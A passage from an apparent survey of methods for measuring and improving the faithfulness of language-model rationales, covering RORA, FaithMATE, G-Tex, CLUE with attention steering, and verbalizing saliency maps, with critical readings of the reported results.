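On image entailment, the word scores had the expected order, but removing the plain text left the image score unchanged. On image questions, removing the plain text raised the image score slightly and lowered the word score. The explanation module with no access to the answering module also scored higher on words than the one that depended on it completely. Ambsdorf suggests that the image question dataset, less than a tenth the size of the entailment dataset, may be too small to show the effect. The image scores were close to 0.5 throughout, so the regions behind the answer and those behind the explanation were on average nearly unrelated. Two further measures, adapted from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, had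 correlations below 0.2 with this similarity, so either at least one of these measures is a poor guide to faithfulness or they measure different parts of it.

### Rationales that give away the answer

To measure whether masking makes a rationale worse, Wiegreffe and colleagues scored rationale quality automatically using simulatability, which is how much more often a helper model answers correctly when it receives the rationale as well as the question. Human rationales raised the helper's accuracy by 19 points on one version of the commonsense questions, while T5's rationales lowered it by 6. One likely reason for the drop is that the score counts correct answers, so a rationale that accurately explains a wrong answer lowers the score by misleading the helper.

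Simulatability also gives high scores to rationales that simply state the answer. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced a score meant to ignore such giveaways. They first train a very simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone and find the words it relies on most. These words are likely to be giveaways, because a model this simple can hardly reason. Another model then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, producing altered copies of every rationale. Finally, they train an evaluator on all the copies, with a penalty that pushes it to rely only on what predicts the correct answer equally well in each of them. The RORA score is the average gain in the log-probability of the correct answer when the evaluator has the rationale, compared with a model that has only the question. For example, raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.18.

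They compared four kinds of rationale for yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning:

| Score | Human-written facts | Same facts plus the answer | Question restated with its answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its safeguards | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Simulatability | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Simulatability scores "The answer is True" about three times as high as a rationale that gives the facts. RORA scores the facts higher, and their score is nearly the same with or without the answer attached. RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human judges, but its correlation with the judges on single rationales was only 0.36.

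RORA measures how much a rationale helps someone reach the correct answer, not how faithful it is to the model's behaviour. When a question is about a document, a rationale can often state the answer without being flawed. For example, "The passage places the club's headquarters in Ankara" contains the answer because the passage does, and it may be exactly what the model relied on.

### Scores that never run the answering model

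RORA, overlap metrics and checks of whether a document supports a rationale all score the finished text using some reference material, without running the model that gave the answer. A rationale that cites the true Newport passage therefore gets the same scores whether the model took its answer from the passage or from memory.

In Ambsdorf's experiment on image questions, an explanation module that received only the question and answer scored 21.6 on METEOR, an overlap metric that also counts synonyms, and 86.6 on BERTScore, compared with 20.6 and 86.4 for the full system. Its text was at least as similar to human explanations as the full system's, although it had no information about the image or how the answering module had used it. A module that received only the answer still scored 18.0 and 83.4. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not report BLEU, partly because a question can have many valid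 rationales and BLEU compares the text with just one.

### Training models on one test at a time

If several tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. They studied step-by-step reasoning, which a model writes before its answer, so the answer can depend on that text. Several of their six tests alter the reasoning text instead of the question.

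| Test | What the researchers do | Result expected if faithful | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut off part of the reasoning | Answer becomes less likely | 0.04 seconds |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | Answer becomes less likely | 0.04 seconds |
| Added mistake | Replace a word with its opposite and let the model continue | Answer becomes less likely | 3.9 seconds |
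| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model continue | Answer stays as likely | 5.4 seconds |
| CC-SHAP | Compare the input words' Shapley values for the answer and for the reasoning | Values are similar | 5 minutes |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the content of one step at a time | Answer changes | 20 minutes |

The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with multiple-choice science and logic questions. For each question they sampled 40 reasoning texts and used one test to find the most and least faithful. They then trained the model either to imitate the most faithful text or to prefer it to the least faithful. They did this with every test except CC-SHAP, which would have taken too long, and measured the trained models on all six tests.

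Training on one of the first four tests improved the result on another of the four in 96 of 144 comparisons (67%). If the tests were unrelated, the expected share would be about half. The worst conflict came from training on added mistakes, which worsened the paraphrase result in 8 of 12 runs. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrase test rewards answers that stay the same when the reasoning changes, while the other three reward answers that change with it.

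They also conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target, because training on it improved the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. But this count leaves out one training run on the logic questions, in which four of the other five results got worse. Including that run gives 48 of 60, or 80%. Training on the first four tests improved the unlearning result in 40 of 48 comparisons, or 83%, so the two directions are about equally reliable. Training on unlearning does improve the first four tests slightly more often than training on one of them improves the others (75% compared with 67%), but each case takes 20 minutes to score instead of a few seconds or less.

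Most of the gains were small, averaging 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training, on scales where the maximum is 1. Merging two separately trained models had a much larger effect. On science questions, merging the Llama models trained on early answering and on filler raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrase score moved from −0.022 to −0.040, further from its ideal value of zero. Reporting only the early-answering score would therefore overstate the improvement in faithfulness.

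None of these tests can show which of the others is right. Sun and colleagues state that there is no gold standard for faithfulness and that they measured how far the tests agree, not whether they are valid. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, had already argued that many such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the text describes the process that produced them.

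The examples from FaithMATE partly support this. Before training, one model chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health, although its reasoning expressed doubt that a spa trip would help. After training, its reasoning supported the choice on the grounds that rest is good for health. FaithMATE attributes most of the improvement shared across several tests to this kind of agreement between reasoning and answer. The agreement makes the reasoning more useful to a reader, and the answer may also depend more on the reasoning. But none of the six tests directly checks whether the reasoning leaves out something else that influenced the answer, which the word-insertion test was designed to detect.

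## Comparisons of three ways to pass attended text to a generator

Insertion tests show that a model's rationale often omits an inserted word that changed its answer. Several groups have tried to prevent this by giving the model the words it attended to most. They can name these words in the prompt, connect them in an extra layer of the network, or raise the model's attention to them while it writes (attention steering). Nobody has yet compared all three on the same model and data, so the evidence comes from narrower comparisons.

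### From attention weights to pairs of phrases

Two of the systems, G-Tex and CLUE, share an extraction step. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes G-Tex, which uses an extra layer. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, which uses prompts and steering. G-Tex appeared at EMNLP in 2025 and CLUE at ACL in 2026.

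In its extraction step, CLUE first chooses the attention head in the model's last layer through which the input words contribute most, in total, to the predicted answer. It then scores pairs of words from different parts of the input, such as a claim and a passage. A pair's score is the average of the two attention weights between the words, one in each direction. CLUE uses decoder-only models, in which a word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so one of the two weights is always zero and the score is half the other.

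Isolated word pairs are hard to interpret, so the last part of the step groups the words with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks. It treats words as nodes and pair scores as link strengths. Each word starts in its own group. The algorithm moves words between groups as long as this concentrates more of the link strength inside groups than chance would predict, then merges each group into one node and repeats. Neighbouring words from the same part of the input that end up in the same group form a span.

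Suppose a claim puts a club's "headquarters" in "Ankara", and a passage puts its "main office" in "Calgary". The pair scores are 0.06 for "headquarters" and "main", 0.08 for "headquarters" and "office", 0.09 for "Ankara" and "Calgary", and about 0.01 for all other pairs. Louvain finds two groups. "Main" and "office" are neighbours, so they become one span, and the span pair "headquarters" / "main office" scores 0.07, the average of its two word-pair scores. "Ankara" / "Calgary" scores 0.09.

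Real spans are often incomplete or too vague to interpret. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 span pairs from health claims and found that 35 contained such a span, for example "D" instead of "vitamin D", or "is not". The step also relies on a single head in the last layer, and highlights of this kind did poorly in the tests where the source of the answer was known.

### The graph layer in G-Tex

The first of G-Tex's four steps is to train an encoder-decoder model, either T5-large or BART-large, to output only the answer. The second is to extract highlights from this model in three versions: single words, word pairs and span pairs. A single word's score is the average attention it receives from the other words in the input.

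In the third step, they turn each highlight into a graph whose nodes are the input tokens. For single words, they take the top 30% and connect them with one another. For word pairs, they take the top 30% of pairs and connect the two words in each. They use all the span pairs, because there are only a few, and connect all the tokens in each pair, both within and across spans. The attention scores determine which words enter the graph, but all connections start with equal weight, so a word that barely made the top 30% counts as much as the one that ranked first.

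The fourth step inserts a graph layer into the encoder and trains the whole model to write the answer followed by a rationale, with human-written rationales as examples. The main version uses a type of graph layer called GraphSAGE, which updates the vector h of each word v as follows:

new hᵥ = σ(W [hᵥ ; average of h over the words connected to v])

The semicolon means the two vectors are joined end to end, W is a matrix learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. If "suit" has the vector (1, 0) and is linked to two words with the vectors (0, 1) and (0, 3), their average is (0, 2), and the layer multiplies W by (1, 0, 0, 2). Each highlighted word receives information directly from the words linked to it.

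Yuan and colleagues place the graph layer three quarters of the way through the encoder, after the 18th of 24 layers in T5-large. Earlier work had found that graph layers are most effective in the later part of a network. The remaining encoder layers attend to all words as usual. The graph therefore gives the chosen words an extra connection, but the model can still base its rationale on words outside the highlight.

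The highlight also comes from a different model than the decision it is supposed to explain. It comes from the model trained in the first step, which only gives answers. Training in the fourth step changes the parameters, and the new model answers the question again. If the two answers differ, the highlight guides the rationale towards evidence for an answer that the second model did not give.

For one baseline, Yuan and colleagues trained the same models on human rationales without any highlights. For the other, they trained the models with an added input sentence that begins "The most important tokens are:" and lists the highlighted words. The study is useful here because this second baseline passes on the same words in a different way.

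### Fewer omissions or fewer changed answers

The main results cover two tasks from the original insertion test: inference between sentences (the e-SNLI dataset) and picking the statement that defies common sense (ComVE). Yuan and colleagues inserted adjectives to make 16 altered versions of each case. Each table cell gives the percentage of unfaithful cases, first among cases where an insertion changed the answer and then among all cases. Lower is better for both, and all figures are averages over five training runs.

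| Highlight and route | T5, e-SNLI | BART, e-SNLI | T5, ComVE | BART, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlight | 47.7 / 17.7 | 57.7 / 22.5 | 92.4 / 69.0 | 91.1 / 70.5 |
| Words, prompt | 43.6 / 14.7 | 57.5 / 24.5 | 93.3 / 68.9 | 90.2 / 68.8 |
| Words, graph | 33.8 / 11.1 | 44.7 / 14.8 | 90.5 / 57.5 | 87.9 / 58.3 |
| Word pairs, prompt | 54.4 / 20.6 | 47.7 / 19.6 | 87.4 / 77.7 | 89.8 / 69.4 |
| Word pairs, graph | 34.3 / 11.0 | 46.9 / 15.7 | 87.5 / 76.9 | 88.2 / 68.1 |
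| Span pairs, prompt | 42.9 / 13.2 | 51.0 / 18.3 | 89.9 / 79.7 | 95.2 / 64.4 |
| Span pairs, graph | 33.3 / 10.1 | 45.2 / 14.6 | 89.6 / 76.4 | 94.3 / 63.8 |

On ComVE with T5, the word graph lowers the share of all cases that fail the test from 69.0% to 57.5%. Of that 11.5-point drop, 10.3 points arise because fewer insertions change the answer at all (about 63% of cases, down from 75%). This lower sensitivity to a random adjective may be a good thing, but when the answer does change, the rationale still fails the test 90.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% without the graph.

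On the same task, the word-pair and span-pair graphs do worse than no highlight, with 76.9% and 76.4% of all cases unfaithful. Among changed answers only, they do slightly better than the word graph. The two measures differ because insertions changed the answer in 85% to 88% of the cases for these two graphs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that single words are the most useful highlight for ComVE, but for T5 this is true only when unfaithfulness is measured over all cases, which favors stable answers.

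Pairs probably help so little on ComVE because of the input format. The first part of every input is the same question about which statement is against common sense, and the second part contains both statements. Each pair must link one part to the other, so pairs connect the fixed question to the statements but never connect the statements with each other, even though the task is to compare them.

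Yuan and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for all 24 comparisons between GraphSAGE and the baseline without highlights, and present them as evidence of lower unfaithfulness. But GraphSAGE has higher unfaithfulness in three of the 24, all on ComVE. The small improvement among changed answers is also not robust. In separate results for two other kinds of graph layer, the baseline scores 87.2% on ComVE with T5, and the word graphs score about 92%.

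The gains on e-SNLI are more convincing. With span pairs and T5, the share of unfaithful cases among those with changed answers falls from 47.7% to 33.3%, so fewer changed answers cannot directly account for the improvement. They may still contribute, because a case counts as unfaithful if, in any of its 16 versions, the answer changes and the rationale omits the inserted word. A model whose answers change less often therefore scores better even if it omits the word just as often. For example, if a model omits the word 30% of the time and the omissions are independent, a case counts as unfaithful with probability 0.30 when one version changes the answer, and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 when five do.

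The third dataset, ECQA, consists of multiple-choice commonsense questions and is the only one in the usual question-answering format, although it has no documents. With T5 and no highlight, 49.3% of cases with changed answers and 24.8% of all cases were unfaithful. The word-pair graph lowered these figures to 44.2% and 21.7%, while naming the words in the prompt raised them to 51.3% and 33.3%. With BART, every method, including the baselines, scored 100% unfaithful, so these scores cannot help to choose between the methods. Yuan and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of the dataset and to BART's vulnerability to insertions. BART may simply have failed to learn to write explanations, since without highlights its rationales shared far fewer words with the human ones than T5's did (0.18 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1).

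Overall, the graph performs better than the prompt. Among changed answers, its figure is lower in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table, by an average of 9.8 points on e-SNLI and 1.3 on ComVE. The smaller differences are within the variation between training runs. The study has no control with randomly chosen words, so it is unclear whether the graph's improvement over the baseline without highlights came from the attention scores or from adding a layer.

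Three doctoral students also rated 100 rationales from each of four T5 models on a scale from 1 to 7. On e-SNLI, overall quality was 6.28 without highlights, 6.06 with the word graph, 6.37 with word pairs and 6.26 with span pairs. On ECQA, the order was similar, and the word graph again scored lowest. The raters agreed only weakly on overall quality. The clearest improvement came from the word-pair graph, which made rationales on ECQA less redundant (4.82 against 4.41). Sun, a co-author of both G-Tex and CLUE, writes in a doctoral thesis submitted in 2026 that the benefits of G-Tex for faithfulness depend on the model and the task.

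### Naming words to a model that follows instructions

T5 and BART had to be trained to use a list of important words, but for a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt can state what the list is for. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* tests this approach with four decoder-only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same three datasets. The model first answers the question and writes a rationale. In each of three rounds, it then receives the five input words with the highest attention scores and revises the rationale. A word's score is the sum of its attributions over all the tokens of the answer.

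The answer stays fixed during the revisions, so fewer changed answers can't explain a better result, as they could with G-Tex. The highlight and the rationale also concern the same answer from the same model. The table gives the percentage of rationales that omit the inserted word when it changed the answer, averaged over the four models.

| Guidance for the revision | ComVE | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
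| None (first rationale) | 70.7 | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| The model's own written critique | 61.9 | 43.3 | 37.6 |
| Five words chosen by the model when asked | 51.2 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| Five words with the highest attention | 50.5 | 29.9 | 27.7 |

Naming the attended words lowers the average over all three datasets from 54.8% to 36.0%. Naming words that the model picks when asked for the important ones lowers it to 37.2%, and naming words chosen by integrated gradients lowers it to 36.3%. Attention therefore improves on the model's own list by about one percentage point. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model specific words to include in the text.

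The insertion test also suits the method unusually well, because the method supplies a short list of input words that will often include the inserted one. The revised rationales are also longer, so they are more likely to mention any given word. Length can't fully explain the improvement, because the written critiques led to much longer rationales but a smaller improvement. The correlational test would be a better check because it doesn't reward mentioning words indiscriminately.

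The paper reports much lower unfaithfulness for its best result on each dataset than for G-Tex, for example 18.2% against 33.3% on e-SNLI. It describes the comparison as not fully controlled, and there are other reasons to set it aside. The 18.2% is for Falcon, whose rationales scored 22.4% before any revision, already well below G-Tex's figure. The 87.2% listed for G-Tex on ComVE is identical to the figure for G-Tex's baseline without highlights. The two studies also count differently, since G-Tex combines all altered versions of a case into a single verdict.

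### Explaining uncertainty with CLUE

CLUE explains why a model is unsure whether two pieces of evidence support a claim, refute it or do neither. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the three probabilities:

u = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.94. The maximum is 1.10, when all three are equal.

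The extraction step finds span pairs between the claim and each piece of evidence, and between the two pieces. GPT-4o, a separate model, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three most important pairs and their labels into a prompt with three worked examples. The model states its verdict and explains how the pairs affect its confidence. A baseline prompt asks for the same kind of explanation, but the model has to find the pairs itself.

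The labels show how two phrases are related, which a highlight alone does not. But the labels are GPT-4o's judgements and may not match how the explaining model treated the phrases. An explanation can correctly report that two passages conflict even if the conflict didn't contribute to the model's uncertainty. The extraction step makes this more likely because it selects the attention head that contributed most to the verdict, and the phrases that led to the verdict may not be the ones that made the model uncertain. As with G-Tex, the model also gives its verdict again after receiving the highlight, this time with a different prompt.

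GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 inspected pairs correctly. Twelve of its 21 errors were agreements that it labelled as unrelated, typically because a span was incomplete. Thirteen of the 21 wrongly labelled pairs appeared in the explanations. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, lowered the main faithfulness score described below from 0.102 to 0.076 on one dataset and from 0.033 to 0.025 on the other.

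### Attention steering

CLUE's second variant uses the same prompt and also steers attention towards the chosen spans while the model writes. It adapts an earlier method called PASTA. If a is the attention weight on a word and β is a small constant, the steered weight is

a/Z for words in the chosen spans, and βa/Z for all other words

Here Z is the total attention on the chosen words plus β times the total on the other words, so that the new weights sum to 1. Sun and colleagues set β to 0.01.

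Suppose the chosen words receive 0.10 of a head's attention and everything else receives 0.90. Then Z = 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.109, and the chosen words' share rises to 0.10/0.109, or about 0.92. The weight of another word falls from 0.30 to about 0.03. The chosen words keep their proportions to one another. If their total share had been only 0.01, it would still rise to about 0.50. As written, the formula also reduces attention to the instructions and to the sentence the model has produced so far, which could make the text less fluent.

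Steering every head could therefore damage the output. Sun and colleagues steer 100 heads. To choose them, they switch off one head at a time on 300 examples, measure how much the entropy changes, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. AT2 uses a similar removal test to decide which heads to trust. CLUE uses its test only to choose which heads to steer, not which words to steer towards.

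Both routes discard information about how important each piece of text was. Once CLUE has selected a span, steering treats it the same whether it ranked first or third, and G-Tex's graph similarly starts with equal connections. *Faithful Serum*, by Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, also aims to make written explanations reflect the evidence a model relied on. Sun describes its method as using importance scores directly to modify attention heads while the model writes the explanation, which could preserve the difference between a strong and a weak influence.

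### Faithfulness to uncertainty

To test the explanations, Sun and colleagues adapted the correlational test. They still inserted adjectives and adverbs but measured each insertion's effect by the absolute change in entropy. The resulting correlation, which they call Entropy-CCT, is positive if explanations tend to mention the inserted words that changed entropy most.

Entropy-CCT does not detect insertions that change the verdict but leave the entropy the same. If an insertion changes the probabilities from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the verdict flips from "supports" to "refutes", but the entropy remains 0.39. The original correlational test would record an effect of 0.85, while Entropy-CCT would record none. That is defensible for explanations of uncertainty, but the scores do not show whether an explanation names the reasons for the verdict.

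The main experiment used 600 claims from each of two datasets, HealthVer and DRUID, with 12 insertions per claim. HealthVer pairs health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID pairs real-world claims with passages from the web.

| Model and dataset | Baseline prompt | Spans in prompt | Spans in prompt, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
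| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

The order is the same in every row, which is good evidence that the spans help and that steering adds something. But even at the best correlation, 0.102, mentions are associated with only about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes. Much of the improvement is a shift from explanations that favoured uninfluential words to ones that hardly favour either influential or uninfluential words. With steering, four of the six correlations are significantly above zero at the 1% level, and the other two, for OLMo and Gemma on HealthVer, are not significant even at 5%. The tests treat the 12 insertions into the same claim as independent, which probably exaggerates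 the significance.

Two further experiments on HealthVer gave higher scores. With three pieces of evidence per claim instead of two, Qwen scored 0.08 with the baseline prompt, 0.10 with spans and 0.13 with steering. Adding the third piece raised the baseline score by more than CLUE had with two pieces. A version of Qwen trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.12 with the baseline prompt, 0.16 with spans and 0.18 with steering, using two pieces of evidence. Steering again scored highest and the baseline lowest, but the choice of model and the amount of evidence affected the scores at least as much as how the spans were passed on.

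Sun and colleagues also checked directly whether the explanations used the supplied pairs. Span coverage is the share of supplied pairs that the explanation mentions. The extraneous share is the share of the explanation's pairs that CLUE did not supply. If CLUE supplies three pairs and the explanation mentions four, only one of which was supplied, coverage is 1/3 and the extraneous share is 3/4.

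In the main experiment, coverage ranged from 0.08 to 0.34 with the prompt alone and from 0.15 to 0.44 with steering. Steering increased coverage for every model and dataset, but even with steering and a prompt that listed the pairs and included an instruction to discuss them, the three main models left out more than half of the pairs. The reasoning model did better, reaching 0.67. Steering reduced the extraneous share in five of the six main comparisons, but raised it for Gemma on DRUID, from 0.43 to 0.47, and in both further experiments.

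### The trade-off between the two variants

Twelve people each ranked Qwen's explanations for ten claims, from a total of 40. For each claim, they compared one explanation from the baseline with one from each CLUE variant. They ranked the baseline first for helpfulness 28% of the time and CLUE first 73% of the time. For overall quality, the figures were 33% and 68%. Sun and colleagues conclude that people chose CLUE about twice as often as the baseline.

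However, the CLUE figures combine two explanations and the baseline figure covers only one, so random choices would have put CLUE first about 67% of the time. That is almost exactly the result for overall quality. The baseline did worst on avoiding redundancy, where it came first 25% of the time instead of the 33% expected by chance, but with 120 rankings even this gap is slightly less than two standard errors. Agreement between participants was also close to zero on most criteria. The study is at best weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations.

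There is even less evidence here for a trade-off between generating with and without steering. Steering has the higher faithfulness score in every comparison, while Sun and colleagues report that people slightly preferred the unsteered variant for overall quality. They suggest that steering keeps the text closer to the extracted spans, which reads badly when a span is a fragment such as "D", while the unsteered model can add points that readers consider important. This is plausible, but the difference in overall quality was small, with average ranks of 1.908 without steering and 1.925 with it, where 1 is best. The steered explanations ranked slightly better for helpfulness, coverage and avoiding redundancy. Sun later summarizes the results as showing that people found the unsteered variant more helpful, which does not fit these averages.

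The preference also depended on the dataset. For helpfulness, people ranked the steered variant higher on DRUID (1.767 against 1.917) and the unsteered one higher on HealthVer (1.867 against 1.967). Sun and colleagues suggest that steering helps more with DRUID's longer and more varied texts. If so, steering might be useful for retrieved documents, but the differences are too small to rely on.

### Which route the comparisons favour

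For encoder-decoder models that can be retrained, the graph layer is the better choice. It clearly outperforms naming the same words in the prompt on e-SNLI and performs about equally well on ComVE. For decoder-only models that follow instructions, naming the words is the sensible first choice because it requires no training and produced large gains on the insertion test. Steering improves Entropy-CCT by an average of 0.035 over a prompt that names the same spans. It barely slows generation, but it requires access to the model's attention and a separate experiment to choose which heads to steer.

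There is stronger evidence for giving the generator specific words than for using attention to choose them. Lists chosen by the model itself worked nearly as well, and neither G-Tex nor CLUE was compared with random highlights. Highlights taken from a different answer would be a more informative control. If the rationale followed them just as readily, the generator would be repeating whatever it was given, and the rationale's faithfulness would depend on the quality of the attribution scores. AT2's scores would then be a better input than the weights of a single head, because removal experiments have shown that they predict which text an answer depends on.

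No one has tested steering without the spans in the prompt either, so its separate effect is unknown. Graph layers have not been tried in decoder-only models, which now generate most rationales. Yuan and colleagues excluded these models because the models predict each word from the vector at the preceding position, which limits how much a graph over the input can influence the text. They expect that decoder-only models would need a different way of combining the graph's vectors with their own.

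None of the three routes has been tested on answering questions from long retrieved documents. About 98% of the e-SNLI inputs timed for G-Tex had fewer than 40 tokens, and CLUE used two or three pieces of evidence. The number of word pairs grows quickly with length. A question of 20 words and ten passages of 100 words have 20,000 word pairs between the question and the passages, and 450,000 between different passages. Louvain would have to find a few useful spans among these pairs, using attention weights that tend to favour passages in certain positions.

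## Describing numerical scores in words

Prompts, graph layers and steering all use attribution scores to guide a rationale about the subject of the question. A system can also describe the scores themselves, in a sentence such as "The answer relied mostly on 'Ankara' and 'headquarters'." This is a narrower claim than a rationale, and anyone with the scores can check it.

In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) formally defined this task. A saliency map gives each word in an input an attribution score, which is positive if the word counts towards the model's output and negative if it counts against it. An attribution method computes the map from the model, and a second component, the verbalizer, turns the map into text. The verbalizer receives only the words and their scores, so Feldhus and colleagues judge it only on whether it reports the map correctly, which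 they call explainer-faithfulness. A description fails if it names a word that isn't in the input or gets the sign of a score wrong. They don't assess whether the map is right about the model.

### A correct description and a fluent one

Suppose a model answers "Ankara" to the question about Newport County, and an attribution method produces these scores, with zero for every other word:

| Word in the input | Score for the answer "Ankara" |
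|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.50 |
| headquarters | 0.25 |
| County | 0.10 |
| Wales | −0.10 |
| its | 0.05 |

A correct description would be "'Ankara' has the highest score, followed by 'headquarters' with half as much. 'Wales' counts slightly against the answer." Readers can look up every part of it in the table.

A more fluent description might be, "The model focused on 'Ankara' and 'headquarters'. It recognised that the question was about a location and dismissed 'Wales' as out of date." The first sentence fits the table, but the second gives a causal explanation that the table doesn't support. The score of −0.10 means that, according to this method, "Wales" made "Ankara" somewhat less likely. It doesn't show why, and none of the scores measure whether the model recognised the type of question.

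Feldhus and colleagues measure how much of the map a description covers by adding up the absolute scores of the words it mentions and dividing by the total for all words. Both descriptions mention "Ankara", "headquarters" and "Wales", so both have a coverage of 0.85. Coverage can show that a description omits important words, but not that it adds an invented reason.

### Templates and GPT-3.5

The study compares two verbalizers. The first, which uses no language model, slides a window over the text to find groups of words whose average score exceeds a threshold. It adds the five highest-scoring single words, merges neighbours into longer phrases, and inserts the best phrases into ready-made sentences about which words were most important. The second verbalizer is the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Its prompt contained the text with a score in brackets after each word, the label the model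 had predicted, and an instruction to explain the prediction briefly using the scores.

The study used BERT to classify 80 film reviews as positive or negative and 120 news articles by topic. The scores came from integrated gradients. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics took part, and seven of them judged each text. Each person read the text with one kind of explanation, guessed BERT's output, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

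| Explanation | Reviews: correct guesses | Reviews: helpfulness | Reviews: ease | News: correct guesses | News: helpfulness | News: ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| Words selected by a separate model | 85.9% | 4.19 | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

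GPT-3.5's descriptions have the highest ratings in every column. On news, people found them more helpful than a heatmap but guessed BERT's output correctly slightly less often with them. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that descriptions are generally easier to understand than heatmaps, but for template-based descriptions this holds only on the reviews.

The 94.1% on reviews is also hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 had access to the label that people had to guess. The researchers deleted the label and close synonyms from its text, but a summary such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still reveals the label. RORA was designed to discount this kind of leak.

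GPT-3.5 also made mistakes when describing the scores. It interpreted negative scores correctly in all the news descriptions but in only 72.5% of the review descriptions. When BERT had predicted "negative sentiment", GPT-3.5 tended to treat negative scores as evidence for that label, although they counted against it. In one description it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and in another it presented "group" and "growth" as important when they had some of the lowest scores. It also mentioned fewer of the top-scoring words than the templates did, partly because it left out function words, which can score highly without looking important to a reader.

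Eight of the participants later rated features of the descriptions from 1 to 5. They rated summaries of the input (4.75) and associations or context (4.50) much higher than numerical scores (2.38). They therefore most liked material that GPT-3.5 had added to the map.

Feldhus and colleagues also trained a T5 model to predict BERT's output from the description alone. It was right for 94.3% of reviews and 91.9% of news articles when the descriptions came from templates, but only 81.3% and 69.2% when they came from GPT-3.5. They take this to confirm that GPT-3.5 is less faithful, but the comparison may not be fair. The GPT-3.5 figures correspond to 65 of 80 and 83 of 120, the sizes of the sets in the human study, while the template figures don't match any whole number of cases in those sets. The researchers had included extra BERT errors in the smaller sets (25% of the reviews and 47% of the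 articles), so the GPT-3.5 descriptions were probably tested on harder cases. The misread signs are better evidence that GPT-3.5 is less faithful.

### Checking a description claim by claim

If a language model writes text that readers prefer but makes mistakes with the scores, one remedy is to check the text against the scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this. The application explains the output of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For attribution, it offers simple gradients, integrated gradients, and occlusion, which hides a piece of the input and measures the effect. It doesn't use attention weights, so the paper's results are about describing scores in general rather than attention scores in particular.

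ELIA computes a score for each pair of input token and output token and displays the scores as a heatmap. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger version of the model that EaGERS uses, receives the heatmap as an image, along with a rule-based summary of the most influential input tokens and the most affected output tokens. It uses both to write an explanation of several sentences.

Qwen then splits its own explanation into separate claims. A program compares claims about quantities with the stored scores, and Qwen judges whether more abstract claims are plausible given the data.

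| Analysis | Verified claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 | 96.8% |
| Circuits | 297 of 308 | 96.4% |

The last two rows show the total results for ELIA's other pages. The function-vector page compares the model's internal vector for a prompt with average vectors for different kinds of task. The circuit page traces learned features through the model's layers.

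The check can be generous. In one example from the paper, Qwen wrote that the token "of" was influential, especially in connecting "capital" to "France", and that this ensured the answer "Paris". ELIA marked the claim as verified because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "of" was influential, but not that it connected the two words. The fluent description of the Ankara scores might pass in the same way. The thresholds also seem to be relative. In the same example, the threshold for a token's highest score is 0.16, exactly half the top value of 0.32. If ELIA always sets it this way, some token will count as significant even when all the scores are tiny.

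The higher rates for circuit explanations don't necessarily mean that the explanations are more accurate. ELIA accepted one claim about the model's early layers partly because it matched "a well-established general principle" about what such layers do. Such a claim can be accepted regardless of what the analysis of the particular prompt found.

### What a verified claim establishes

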